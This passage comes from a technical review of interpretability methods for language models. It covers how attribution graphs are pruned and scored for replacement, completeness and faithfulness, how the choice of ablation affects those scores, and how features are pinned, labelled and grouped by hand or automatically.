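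The unscaled edges have a related problem because they no longer add up to the target's input. *DifFRACT* (2026) measures this loss for an image-generating diffusion model. Pruning in the same two stages increased the average error in these sums by about 4 percentage points. It reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about 10, much smaller reductions than in Ameisen and colleagues' work. This may be partly because nodes from different positions had already been merged.

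### Budgets and cutoffs

Some rules for when to stop pruning are simpler. Chen and colleagues keep a fixed number of features, $K$, on every prompt. Marks and colleagues keep every node whose estimated indirect effect has an absolute value above a cutoff.

These rules can give very different results. Suppose ten features each have an effect of 0.5 on prompt A, a hundred features each have an effect of 0.05 on prompt B, and all other features have no effect on either prompt.

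| Rule | Kept on prompt A | Kept on prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the total effect | 8 | 80 |
| Budget of 50 features | 10, plus 40 with no effect | 50 |
| Cutoff of 0.1 | 10 | 0 |

A cumulative threshold limits the share of the total that pruning can remove, but the graph may still be too large to read. Chen and colleagues use a fixed budget because it limits the work of interpreting the features. Their budget counts a feature twice if it is active at two token positions, and the number of distinct features to interpret depends on how much the selections for different prompts overlap. A cutoff has the same meaning on every prompt, but it can miss an effect spread over many features.

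Researchers can also combine these rules. By default, Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer limits the graph to 7,500 feature nodes and then applies the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from interpretable nodes. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, give exact formulas for both. The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features:

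$$\text{Replacement} = \sum_{e} B_{t,e},$$

where $e$ runs over the token embeddings and $B_{t,e}$ is the influence of $e$ on the output $t$. The rest of the influence starts at error nodes.

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each feature and for the output, let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that doesn't come from error nodes. The score is the average of these shares, weighted by influence:

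$$\text{Completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}},$$

where the output itself has a weight of 1. A node with 80% of its input from features adds to the completeness score even if those features receive most of their own input from errors. The replacement score gives no credit for a path that starts at an error node, however many features it passes through afterwards.

To score a pruned graph, Ameisen and colleagues count the dropped nodes as errors. The invented graph then has these scores:

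| Threshold | Nodes kept | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | token, f1 | 0.375 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | token, f1, f3 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 0.95 | token, f1, f3, f2 | 0.8125 | 0.92 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the only complete path runs from the token through f1 to the output. The token supplies half of the input to f1, and f1 supplies three quarters of the input to the output, so the replacement score is $0.5 \times 0.75 = 0.375$. The completeness score is $(1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.5)/(1 + 0.75) = 0.64$. At 0.95, both scores are the same as for the unpruned graph, because the only node pruned was already an error node.

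The threshold applies to a sum that counts each path once for every node on it. The replacement score counts a path only once, and only if every node on it is present. So a threshold of 0.8 doesn't mean that the graph explains 80% of the prediction.

For the same reason, long paths lower the replacement score much more than the completeness score. Ameisen and colleagues report both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". With a cross-layer transcoder, the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement was only 0.37.

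Path length can explain most of this gap. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If the probability that each step is error-free equals the completeness score, the probability that the whole path is error-free is $0.80^{2.3} = 0.60$ with the cross-layer transcoder and $0.78^{3.7} = 0.40$ with per-layer ones. These values are close to the actual replacement scores.

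Ameisen and colleagues also report how the threshold affects the graph for a prompt in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group":

| Threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04. Pruning from 55 to 27 removes far fewer nodes but lowers it by 0.12, so the loss per node is about ten times as large. The default is already in the range where further pruning lowers completeness sharply. A researcher who can manage 137 nodes has good reason to use 0.9 instead, at least on this prompt.

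Both scores measure how little of the graph consists of errors, so a high score doesn't mean anyone can understand the graph. Neurons leave no reconstruction error, so a graph of all the MLP neurons has a perfect replacement score of 1, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes.

The scores also depend on how many features are active. Zhuo and colleagues compared four kinds of cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B on 100 prompts. Theirs scored highest, with 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness, and had 360 active features per token. A JumpReLU transcoder came second on replacement, at 0.589, although its reconstructions were the worst of the four. It had 452 active features per token, which they think gave the influence more paths to follow.

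In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores also increased with the length of the conversation, so comparisons are most informative when the prompts are the same and the dictionaries have similar numbers of active features.

### Running the pruned circuit

A more direct test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and compare the model's output with the original. One measure of the difference is the KL divergence between the two output distributions.

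Another is circuit faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that the circuit preserves:

$$\text{Faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the chosen output number, such as a logit difference, averaged over a dataset. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node ablated. If the logit difference is 4.0 for the full model, 3.3 for the circuit and 0.5 with every node ablated, faithfulness is $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4.0 - 0.5) = 0.8$.

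The opposite test ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. If the logit difference falls to 0.85, the rest of the model has a faithfulness of $0.35/3.5 = 0.1$. The ideal result is 0, which would mean that the rest of the model cannot do the task without the circuit. Marks et al. and Arora et al. call this measure "completeness", but it is different from the completeness score of an attribution graph, for which 1 is ideal.

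The two tests can disagree when the model has more than one way to reach an answer. If either of two groups of features can produce "Austin" on its own, keeping just one group gives a faithfulness of 1, but ablating that group barely affects the answer because the other group can still produce it.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports that on some prompts, a small circuit of neurons reproduced the prediction even though the model could still make much the same prediction without it. With 20 neurons each, 14 of the 16 circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but ablating the circuit reduced the probability of the right token to a fifth or less in only 11 cases.

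Faithfulness can also exceed 1, and averaged 1.01 for these circuits. It exceeds 1 when the parts outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance, so ablating them makes the answer more likely than in the full model. A value of 1.3 is therefore as far from the model's behavior as 0.7, and an average close to 1 can result from errors in both directions that cancel out.

Comparing a circuit with random circuits of the same size is a useful check but easy to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit outperforms all 100.

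### How faithful small circuits are

Marks and colleagues found circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M in which fewer than 100 nodes account for most of the performance. They tested the circuits on held-out examples of four sentence types, with openings such as "The parents" and "The secretaries near the cars". Ablating just a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the model's ability to do the task, even with all the SAE errors left in place. Ablating neurons instead took hundreds to produce the same effect.

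These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons did almost perfectly on both tests. The original numbers also benefited from the researchers' choice to ablate nothing before layer 2. They left those layers alone because features there tend to respond to specific words and might not carry over to new sentences. Some of the circuits' performance came from the residual stream's error nodes, which nobody could interpret, and removing these nodes severely damaged the circuits.

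The circuit that Marks and colleagues examined most closely was much less faithful. It concerned sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb must agree with the distant noun "athlete". To keep the number of nodes manageable, they set the cutoff at 0.1, which left 86 nodes and gave a faithfulness of 0.21.

The circuit's structure is understandable. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the subject's number to that point. The model may well do part of the task this way, but the circuit alone accounts for only about a fifth of the performance.

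Chen and colleagues' more recent results for Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B show a similar trade-off. They used two tasks. One was indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The other was a docstring task, based on the documentation inside Python code. The table gives the average KL divergence on IOI for each method of choosing features:

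| Method | Llama, K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 | Gemma, K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 |
| One at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| RelP | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| FAP | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| FAP-Synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

RelP is a gradient method that replaces the model's nonlinearities with linear approximations. FAP and FAP-Synergy are the gradient-based scores described in the previous section.

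Replacing features one at a time works well at $K = 50$, where it is slightly better than FAP-Synergy on Gemma. It barely improves at larger $K$ because the remaining features all score zero. The gradient methods keep improving and are almost equal by $K = 200$.

The methods differ less on the docstring task, especially on Gemma. With 50 features on Gemma, choosing them by activation size gave a divergence of 0.43, compared with 0.40 for the best methods.

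Chen and colleagues also measured faithfulness on IOI:

| Method | Llama, K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 | Gemma, K = 50 | K = 100 | K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| FAP | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| FAP-Synergy | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The best circuits of 200 features, less than 5% of those active on a typical prompt, recover about half of the model's preference for the right name. On IOI, it took roughly 4,000 randomly chosen active features to match the KL divergence of 100 features chosen by FAP. But a circuit of 50 features, about as many as a person would want to study, misses around two thirds of the behavior. Faithfulness also varies a lot between prompts. For Gemma, its standard deviation was about as large as its average at $K = 50$ and $K = 100$.

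### Features that matter only together

A feature can fall below the threshold because it matters only in combination with others. FAP-Synergy rescues some of these features when they are close to the cutoff. Its adjusted score is

$$S' = z_{\text{base}} + \lambda \max(0, z_{\text{syn}}).$$

Here $z_{\text{base}}$ is the feature's FAP score relative to the median score of the features ranked safely above the cutoff. $z_{\text{syn}}$ is the feature's median synergy with eight of those safe features, divided by the median individual effect of the eight. Chen and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 3.

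Suppose the median safe feature has a FAP score of 0.20 and a feature near the cutoff has a score of 0.10, so $z_{\text{base}} = 0.5$. If the feature near the cutoff has a median synergy of 0.03 and its partners have a median effect of 0.15, then $z_{\text{syn}} = 0.2$ and its adjusted score is $0.5 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.1$. It then outranks a feature with a FAP score of 0.14 and no synergy, whose adjusted score is 0.7.

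On IOI, 50 features chosen this way matched the KL divergence of about 75 chosen by FAP or RelP. That would cut the work of interpreting them by a third, although the synergy tests take extra computation. At $K = 400$ and above, the methods perform about equally well, and Chen and colleagues recommend plain FAP or RelP.

The adjustment misses some combinations. It tests features near the cutoff only with features already safe from pruning, so two features that depend on each other will both be lost if both are near the cutoff. It also tests only pairs, and an effect that requires three features at once produces no synergy in any pair.

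Pruning by influence can also lose combinations of nodes. At the default threshold, it removes about 90% of the nodes, which together account for about 20% of the summed influence. Each of these nodes is negligible alone, but hundreds of them could together represent something important that would be missing from the pruned graph.

### Suppressed features

Suppressed features, such as Haiku's "can't answer" features, have no node in the graph, so pruning cannot keep them. Suppose such a feature receives +3 from features for questions and −4 from a feature for Michael Jordan. Its total input is −1, so it is inactive. The graph shows neither the feature nor the −4 that suppressed it. If the researcher ablates the Michael Jordan feature, the input rises to +3 and the model may decline to answer. The Michael Jordan feature therefore has a large effect that its influence score does not include.

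It is hard to know which of the tens of millions of inactive features to add to the graph. Ameisen and colleagues expect the main solution to be comparing similar prompts, like the ones about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin. They also suggest ablating active features one at a time and collecting the inactive ones that switch on. This wouldn't require a guess in advance, but it would miss an inactive feature if either of two active features is enough to keep it off.

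Looking at the dictionary's weights directly, without a prompt, doesn't easily solve the problem either. Many of these weights connect features that are never active together and so have no effect in practice. The natural way to filter them out is to keep only connections between features that are sometimes active together, but this also removes important connections in which one feature always switches another off, because those two features are never active together.

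### Routine features and the choice of ablation

Routine features such as "this is a math problem" often survive automatic pruning, and researchers then remove them by hand. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the behavior their final diagrams account for, because the diagrams omit these features even though the behavior depends on them.

The kind of ablation determines whether leaving out a routine feature lowers a circuit's faithfulness. In the earlier example, setting the capitals feature to zero lowered the "Austin" logit by 2, while setting it to its average lowered the logit by only 0.2. Under mean ablation, the feature therefore keeps almost all of its effect on the logit even when the circuit leaves it out.

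Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much such choices can matter. They retested a well-known circuit of attention heads that does the IOI task in GPT-2. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues changed one aspect of the test at a time:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores.
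- Copying in activations from contrasting prompts gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was clear only when they ablated whole heads.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only at the positions that the circuit specifies, also gave lower scores.
- Averaging over a larger set of prompts to get the replacement values gave higher scores.

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below zero. The score also depended on whether the averaging was done before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives $2/2.25 = 89\%$. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives $(75\% + 200\%)/2 = 138\%$.

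A single average also hides how unreliable the circuit was on individual prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer built from a known program, which calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection in this model carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection if ablating it means setting it to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if ablating it means copying its value from another input, which changes nothing. Three algorithms for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this model because earlier researchers had judged them against the circuit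 for zeroed values. All three were perfect when judged against the circuit for copied values, which matched how the algorithms worked.

So the correct ablation may depend on what the researcher wants to explain. Zero ablation is suited to explaining why GPT-2 produces a name at all, while mean ablation is suited to explaining how it picks the right name, given that it will produce one.

Later work has mostly confirmed that choosing an ablation method is difficult. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation because copying activations from contrasting prompts had produced circuits that were less complete and seemed unsatisfying on inspection, even though it made good scores easier to get. The paper's final circuits still didn't fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent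 if the explanation is right.

Zero ablation may set a component to an unusual value, so *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with average values instead. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which studies attention heads, faithfulness was more variable under zero ablation. One comparison set of heads in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored very well when the researchers kept only those heads, but removing them did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The high score may have come from redundant heads, or from the removal of other heads that had been interfering.

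Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Marks and colleagues set features to their averages and started at layer 2, while Chen and colleagues measured performance relative to a fully corrupted input, so their scores of 0.21 and 0.43 don't show which circuit is better. Within one study, reporting results for both zero and mean ablation is useful because a large gap between them suggests that the circuit relies on features that are active throughout the dataset.

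### How sparse the dictionary should be

A researcher can get a small graph either by pruning heavily or by training a dictionary in which fewer features are active. Shabalin, Piotrowski and colleagues compared these two methods in their part of the joint review *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025). They trained transcoders of the same design with different levels of sparsity, pruned the resulting graphs by different amounts, and compared the replacement scores of graphs with the same final size.

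Less sparse dictionaries with some pruning scored higher than very sparse dictionaries with none, but too much pruning was harmful. The researchers estimate that the dictionary should have about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph. A graph with 20 features per token would therefore need a dictionary with 100 to 200 active features per token.

A likely reason is that pruning can take the prediction into account. A dictionary selects its active features without information about which output the researcher wants to explain. Whatever it fails to reconstruct goes into the error nodes, and later steps can't recover it. Allowing more active features reduces these errors slowly. In Zhuo and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number lowered the unexplained variance by about 9%.

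The rule is rough because it comes from small models and from replacement scores, which don't measure whether the features are easy to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues chose the sparsity of their dictionaries partly by which graphs made sense to them, and aimed for at most a few hundred active features per token.

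## Pinning features and grouping them into named concepts

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To turn it into a diagram with a handful of labeled boxes, a researcher picks out the nodes that seem to matter, works out what each one represents, and merges those that play the same role. Researchers mostly do this by hand, which takes one to two hours per graph according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

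### Tracing back and pinning

The interface of Hanna and colleagues' circuit-tracer has four panes:

- the whole pruned graph, with a control for pruning it further
- the nodes with the strongest edges into and out of the selected node
- the selected feature's strongest text examples and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses, with a place to type a label
- the pinned nodes and the edges between them

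Researchers often start at the output token and work backwards. They click on it, look through its strongest inputs, pin the ones that seem important, and do the same for each pinned node until they reach the tokens of the prompt.

A researcher can pin a feature at one token and ignore it at another. The page's web address stores all the pins, groups and labels, so a circuit is easy to share and a script can extract the groups for later experiments. The address for Hanna and colleagues' Dallas circuit includes a "Texas" group of six features from layers 4 to 20, all on the token "Dallas". The researchers also pinned one of these features on the token "is", but left that pin ungrouped.

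Neuronpedia offers the same interface without requiring code, and adds feature labels written by a language model. In August 2025, Lin announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* that users could also change the values of nodes and groups from the graph page, as well as the values of features that aren't in the graph. The same update added graphs for Qwen3-4B, at first only for prompts of up to 64 tokens.

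### What activates a feature and what it promotes

Features in early layers often respond to one word or a few closely related words, and a researcher can label them from the text examples that activate them. Features in late layers often promote a particular next token, so the list of tokens they promote is more useful for labeling them. By convention, their labels start with "say", as in "say Austin".

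The text examples of a "say" feature can be misleading because they highlight the words before the one it promotes. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, describe a feature that is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt and looks like a feature for that word. On other prompts, it is active on "is", "the" and "as", but mainly when "capital" comes next. Its activation is 3.6 on the Dallas prompt and about 63 just before "capital" in another. They therefore label it "say capital".

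Features in middle layers are harder to label, so Ameisen and colleagues also looked at which other features they connect to. This is reasonable, but it makes the label weaker evidence for the circuit. If a researcher labels a feature "Texas" partly because it promotes "Austin", then finding that a Texas feature promotes "Austin" tells us little new, because that connection was already used to choose the label.

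A feature's weights offer a more independent check, since they don't depend on any text examples. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, calculate two scores for each token in the vocabulary:

$$l_E = W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}\, W_E^{\top}, \qquad l_U = \text{FinalNorm}\big(W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}\big)\, W_U.$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}^{(i)}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}^{(i)}$ are the encoder and decoder directions of feature $i$, $W_E$ contains the embedding of every token, $W_U$ contains the vectors the model uses to compute logits, and FinalNorm is the model's last normalization step. A high score in $l_E$ means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high score in $l_U$ means the feature promotes the token.

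Liu and Deng count a feature as readable if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the scores are concentrated on few tokens. In SAEs for Gemma-2 2B and 9B, about a quarter of features were readable from the tokens they promote, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. In Llama 3.1 8B, few features in the first layers were readable from the tokens they promote, but more than half were in the last layer. Llama features that were readable from the tokens that activate them were more common in the early layers, and there were almost none after the first third of the layers.

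In Llama, at least, the trends fit the usual practice of reading early features by their inputs and late features by their outputs. The percentages are less informative than the trends, because Liu and Deng set each cutoff at the median of one chosen layer. They also checked the readings by setting features to zero. In 88 to 100% of pairs, zeroing a readable feature changed the logit of its top token more than zeroing a comparison feature of similar size did.

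### Features that direct attention

Some features are important but have no clear list of tokens, because they affect where the model attends. An attention head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to. A feature can change the query, which affects which positions the current position attends to, or the key, which affects how much attention the feature's own position receives.

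Liu and Deng estimate both effects from the weights. If $q_i$ is feature $i$'s contribution to the query in the next layer's attention head and $k_j$ is feature $j$'s contribution to the key, their attention score is

$$s_{i,j} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of these vectors. Applying the softmax function over all the features $j$ gives the share of attention that $i$ would give to each one. Liu and Deng call a feature a "query specialist" if more than 95% of its attention in some head goes to just ten features. They call it a "key hub" if it receives on average more than 25% of the attention of the ten features that attend to it most.

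Both types appeared at every depth. In the median pair of each test, removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature. For key hubs, the ratio was between 9 and 37. The categories overlap, because a feature can both direct attention and have a readable list of tokens.

An attribution graph has no edges for effects on attention patterns, which is a problem when pinning features. A feature that mainly directs attention may have unclear examples and weak edges, so a researcher has little reason to pin it.

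### Three "digital" features in one group

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate grouping on the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". "DAG" is a single token, so the model has to combine the initials of three words in one step.

Three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to different capitalizations of the word or to its use in different contexts, which could be important for another prompt. Here, only the fact that the word starts with D matters. The features also have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merged them into a supernode called "Digital".

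The rest of the diagram follows the same pattern. The features for each word promote features for writing its initial in the right place, and these promote features for the whole acronym. For example, "Digital" promotes "say D_", where the underscore stands for any letter, and "Analytics" promotes "say _A". Both words contribute to "say DA_", which leads to "say DAG" and the output. The "say D_" group contains six features, while "say _A" contains only one. Two further groups represent being inside an acronym and following an N at the start of one. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by directing attention.

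They group features that respond to similar contexts, promote similar tokens, or have similar edges, depending on what they want to show. They generally want the members of a group to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. Otherwise the group's total effect could be misleading. If one member added 2 to the "DAG" logit and another subtracted 1.5, the group would appear to have an effect of only 0.5.

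Ameisen and colleagues also tried clustering features automatically by their decoder directions or by their edges. Neither method produced all the groups they needed, which makes sense because the right grouping depends on the prompt. For example, the decoder direction of a "digital" feature doesn't indicate that only the word's first letter will matter.

### Edges between groups

Once the features are in groups, the diagram needs a single edge from each source group $N_s$ to each target group $N_t$. Ameisen and colleagues compute it as

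$$E(N_t, N_s) = \frac{\sum_{t \in N_t} x_t \sum_{s \in N_s} A'_{t,s}}{\sum_{t \in N_t} x_t}.$$

$A'_{t,s}$ is the normalized edge from node $s$ to node $t$, or the share of $t$'s input that comes from $s$. The weight $x_t$ ("frac_external") is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. The edge between two groups is the average share of input that members of the target group receive from the source group, with more weight on members that get less of their input from their own group.

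For an invented example, suppose "say D_" has just two features. The first receives 30%, 20% and 10% of its input from the three "digital" features, for a total of 60%, and nothing from its own group. The other receives 20% from the "digital" features and 60% from its fellow member, so its weight is 0.4. The edge from "Digital" to "say D_" is then

$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2}{1 + 0.4} = 0.49.$$

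An unweighted average would be 0.40, which would understate the connection because most of the other feature's input has already passed through the group.

### Wrong labels and narrow features

Even careful researchers mislabel features. When Ameisen and colleagues labeled addition features from text examples, they confused a "6 + 9" feature with one for sums ending in 5. They also had trouble telling apart features for approximate sums with different degrees of precision. Some features seemed to respond to just a few numbers, but only because those numbers were common in the text. Labels for less clear-cut concepts, such as "harmful request", may hide many important differences that nobody has noticed.

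Features can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found that every "say during" feature was active on only some of them. The features tended to be narrower in larger dictionaries, which is called feature splitting. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a more general one, which might leave a feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

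Supernodes partly solve this problem by grouping the separate features together. But a "say during" group on one prompt may share few features with a group of the same name on another, so it is hard to tell whether two circuits with the same labels use the same mechanism.

Other features are too broad. When the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", the group for Michael Jordan includes features for the name "Michael", for other celebrities, and for unrelated concepts. One is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include polysemantic features like this if one of their meanings is relevant to the prompt. The group's label therefore describes what its features have in common on this prompt, and may describe any of them poorly on other prompts.

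### Automated grouping with probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo automate grouping by testing how each feature responds to a few related prompts. They introduced the method in 2025 and presented it at a 2026 workshop under its earlier title, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*. It works as follows:

1. Build a graph with a cross-layer transcoder for Gemma-2 2B, and keep the features that account for 95% of the total influence.
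2. Have a language model write four or five "probe prompts" about the concepts in the original prompt, such as "A state in the United States is Texas".
3. Record where each feature is most active in each probe prompt.
4. Use fixed rules to assign each feature a role and a name.
5. Merge the features that have the same role and name.

The rules test each feature for four roles in order. A feature represents a specific word if its activation peaks on that word in at least 80% of the probe prompts and never peaks on a different one. It is a "say" feature if it is in layer 7 or later and is much more active on words like "is" and "the" than on words with more content. It represents a relationship if its activation is spread across the prompt. Most of the remaining features represent broader concepts.

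On the Dallas prompt, this method put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Birardi and Paulo tested such groups by trying to make the model answer a different question. For example, they suppressed the groups from a prompt about Indiana, added those from a prompt about Minnesota, and checked whether the model now named Minnesota's capital.

They compared the results with two baselines. One used random features from outside the groups, with the same number in each layer. The other used the features with the most influence, up to the same total influence as the groups. The table shows how often the model switched to the intended answer:

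| Questions | Pairs tested | Labeled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of U.S. states | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The labels clearly contain information that influence scores don't. However, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups for each pair, searched for a strength that worked when the default failed, and counted a success if any attempt succeeded. The default combination of city, state and capital was the best for only 15% of the pairs of states. The random baseline used the same search over strengths but tried only three sets of features per pair, a difference too small to explain the gap for state capitals. The results therefore show that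 the groups can control the answer, but not that someone could predict from the labels which groups to change.

Birardi and Paulo also compared their groups with groups made by human researchers, though only for the Dallas prompt. They tried to switch the answer to "Austin" from each of the other 49 state capitals, and succeeded 40 times with their own Dallas groups and 38 times with the human researchers' groups. The groups for the other state always came from the automated method, so the comparison covers only half of each intervention. The human researchers still did well, given that they had pinned only 21 features.

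All four sets of questions require two steps of factual recall. Birardi and Paulo adjusted the rules on a few pilot circuits and did not test how changing the thresholds affects the results, so the method may need new rules for other tasks.

### Automated grouping with a language model

Patel and colleagues use a simpler method, in which GPT-5 mini writes a short description of each feature and then groups the descriptions. It bases each description on five text examples and the tokens the feature promotes and suppresses. It forms groups from the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and finally merges, renames or deletes groups. Patel and colleagues instruct it to keep features for a concept separate from "say" features for the same concept. This costs about 5 cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features, and about 60 cents for one with 585.

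Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human-made ones on 15 Gemma-2 2B graphs that Hanna and colleagues had annotated. A language model described each group and then took two tests. In the first, it had to pick which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to a member of the group. In the second, it had to pick which five of ten text excerpts activate features in the group.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Groups | Correct feature | Correct excerpts |
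|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | – | 10% | 50% |

The test with feature descriptions favors GPT-5 mini, which formed its groups from descriptions like these. A human may have grouped features by their edges instead, and such a group can be correct even if its features have different descriptions. The test with text excerpts is fairer, and on it the human and automated groups did about equally well.

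Patel and colleagues then tried 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about U.S. states and half about countries. Their method found a group for the intermediate step, such as "Texas", in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed features that were in the graph, and in the third, the pruned graph had no such features. Setting the groups' activations to zero generally made the right answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely.

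This is impressive, but the task suits the method unusually well. Patel and colleagues give GPT-5 mini the prompt and the model's most likely answers, so it could guess that "Texas" should be one of the groups. They instruct it to take names only from the feature descriptions, and the interventions show that the groups aren't just guesses. But they also instruct it to preserve intermediate reasoning steps and to lean towards keeping groups for neighboring states, and they had no human or random groups to compare with on these questions.

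The method did much worse on about 200 addition problems. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most of the others had names like "digit tokens" or "plus sign". Yet on a sample of 20 graphs from these problems, GPT-5 mini picked the correct feature 87% of the time. So a group can be coherent and easy to recognize without helping to explain how the model reaches its answer.

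### What selection leaves out

A researcher is more likely to pin a feature that makes sense than one that doesn't. If the "Austin" logit receives an input of 3 from features for Texas and 6 from features with no obvious meaning, a diagram of only the Texas features will look like a complete explanation but cover only a third of the logit's input.

Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether their hand-picked subgraphs were sufficient, so their diagrams wouldn't reveal such a gap. They also left readers to judge whether the groups were coherent. It makes sense not to penalize a diagram for omitting a routine feature such as "this is a math problem". But someone looking at the finished diagram can't tell whether a missing feature was routine, and therefore safe to ignore, or just hard to understand.

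In Birardi and Paulo's results, the 21 features that people pinned for the Dallas prompt had a completeness score of 0.70 but a replacement score of only 0.30. So 70% of the influence on the answer either came from error nodes or passed through at least one feature that nobody had pinned. The automated method raised the replacement score to 0.53, but it used 458 features, about 22 times as many.

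Automated grouping is also selective. Patel and colleagues tell GPT-5 mini to set aside grammatical features and to delete groups with no clear connection to the model's reasoning. On the questions about capitals, it left 40% of the features ungrouped, even though pruning had already reduced the graphs to about 45 features each. When the graphs used MLP neurons instead of transcoder features, it left 78% of the neurons ungrouped.

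The graphs themselves were also selected. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 incomplete passages from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 choose the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting. In one, Gemma completes "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers are active although the passage never mentions water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning ahead. This is a good way to find hypotheses, but we can't learn much about how often the model plans from two examples selected from 1,000 passages.

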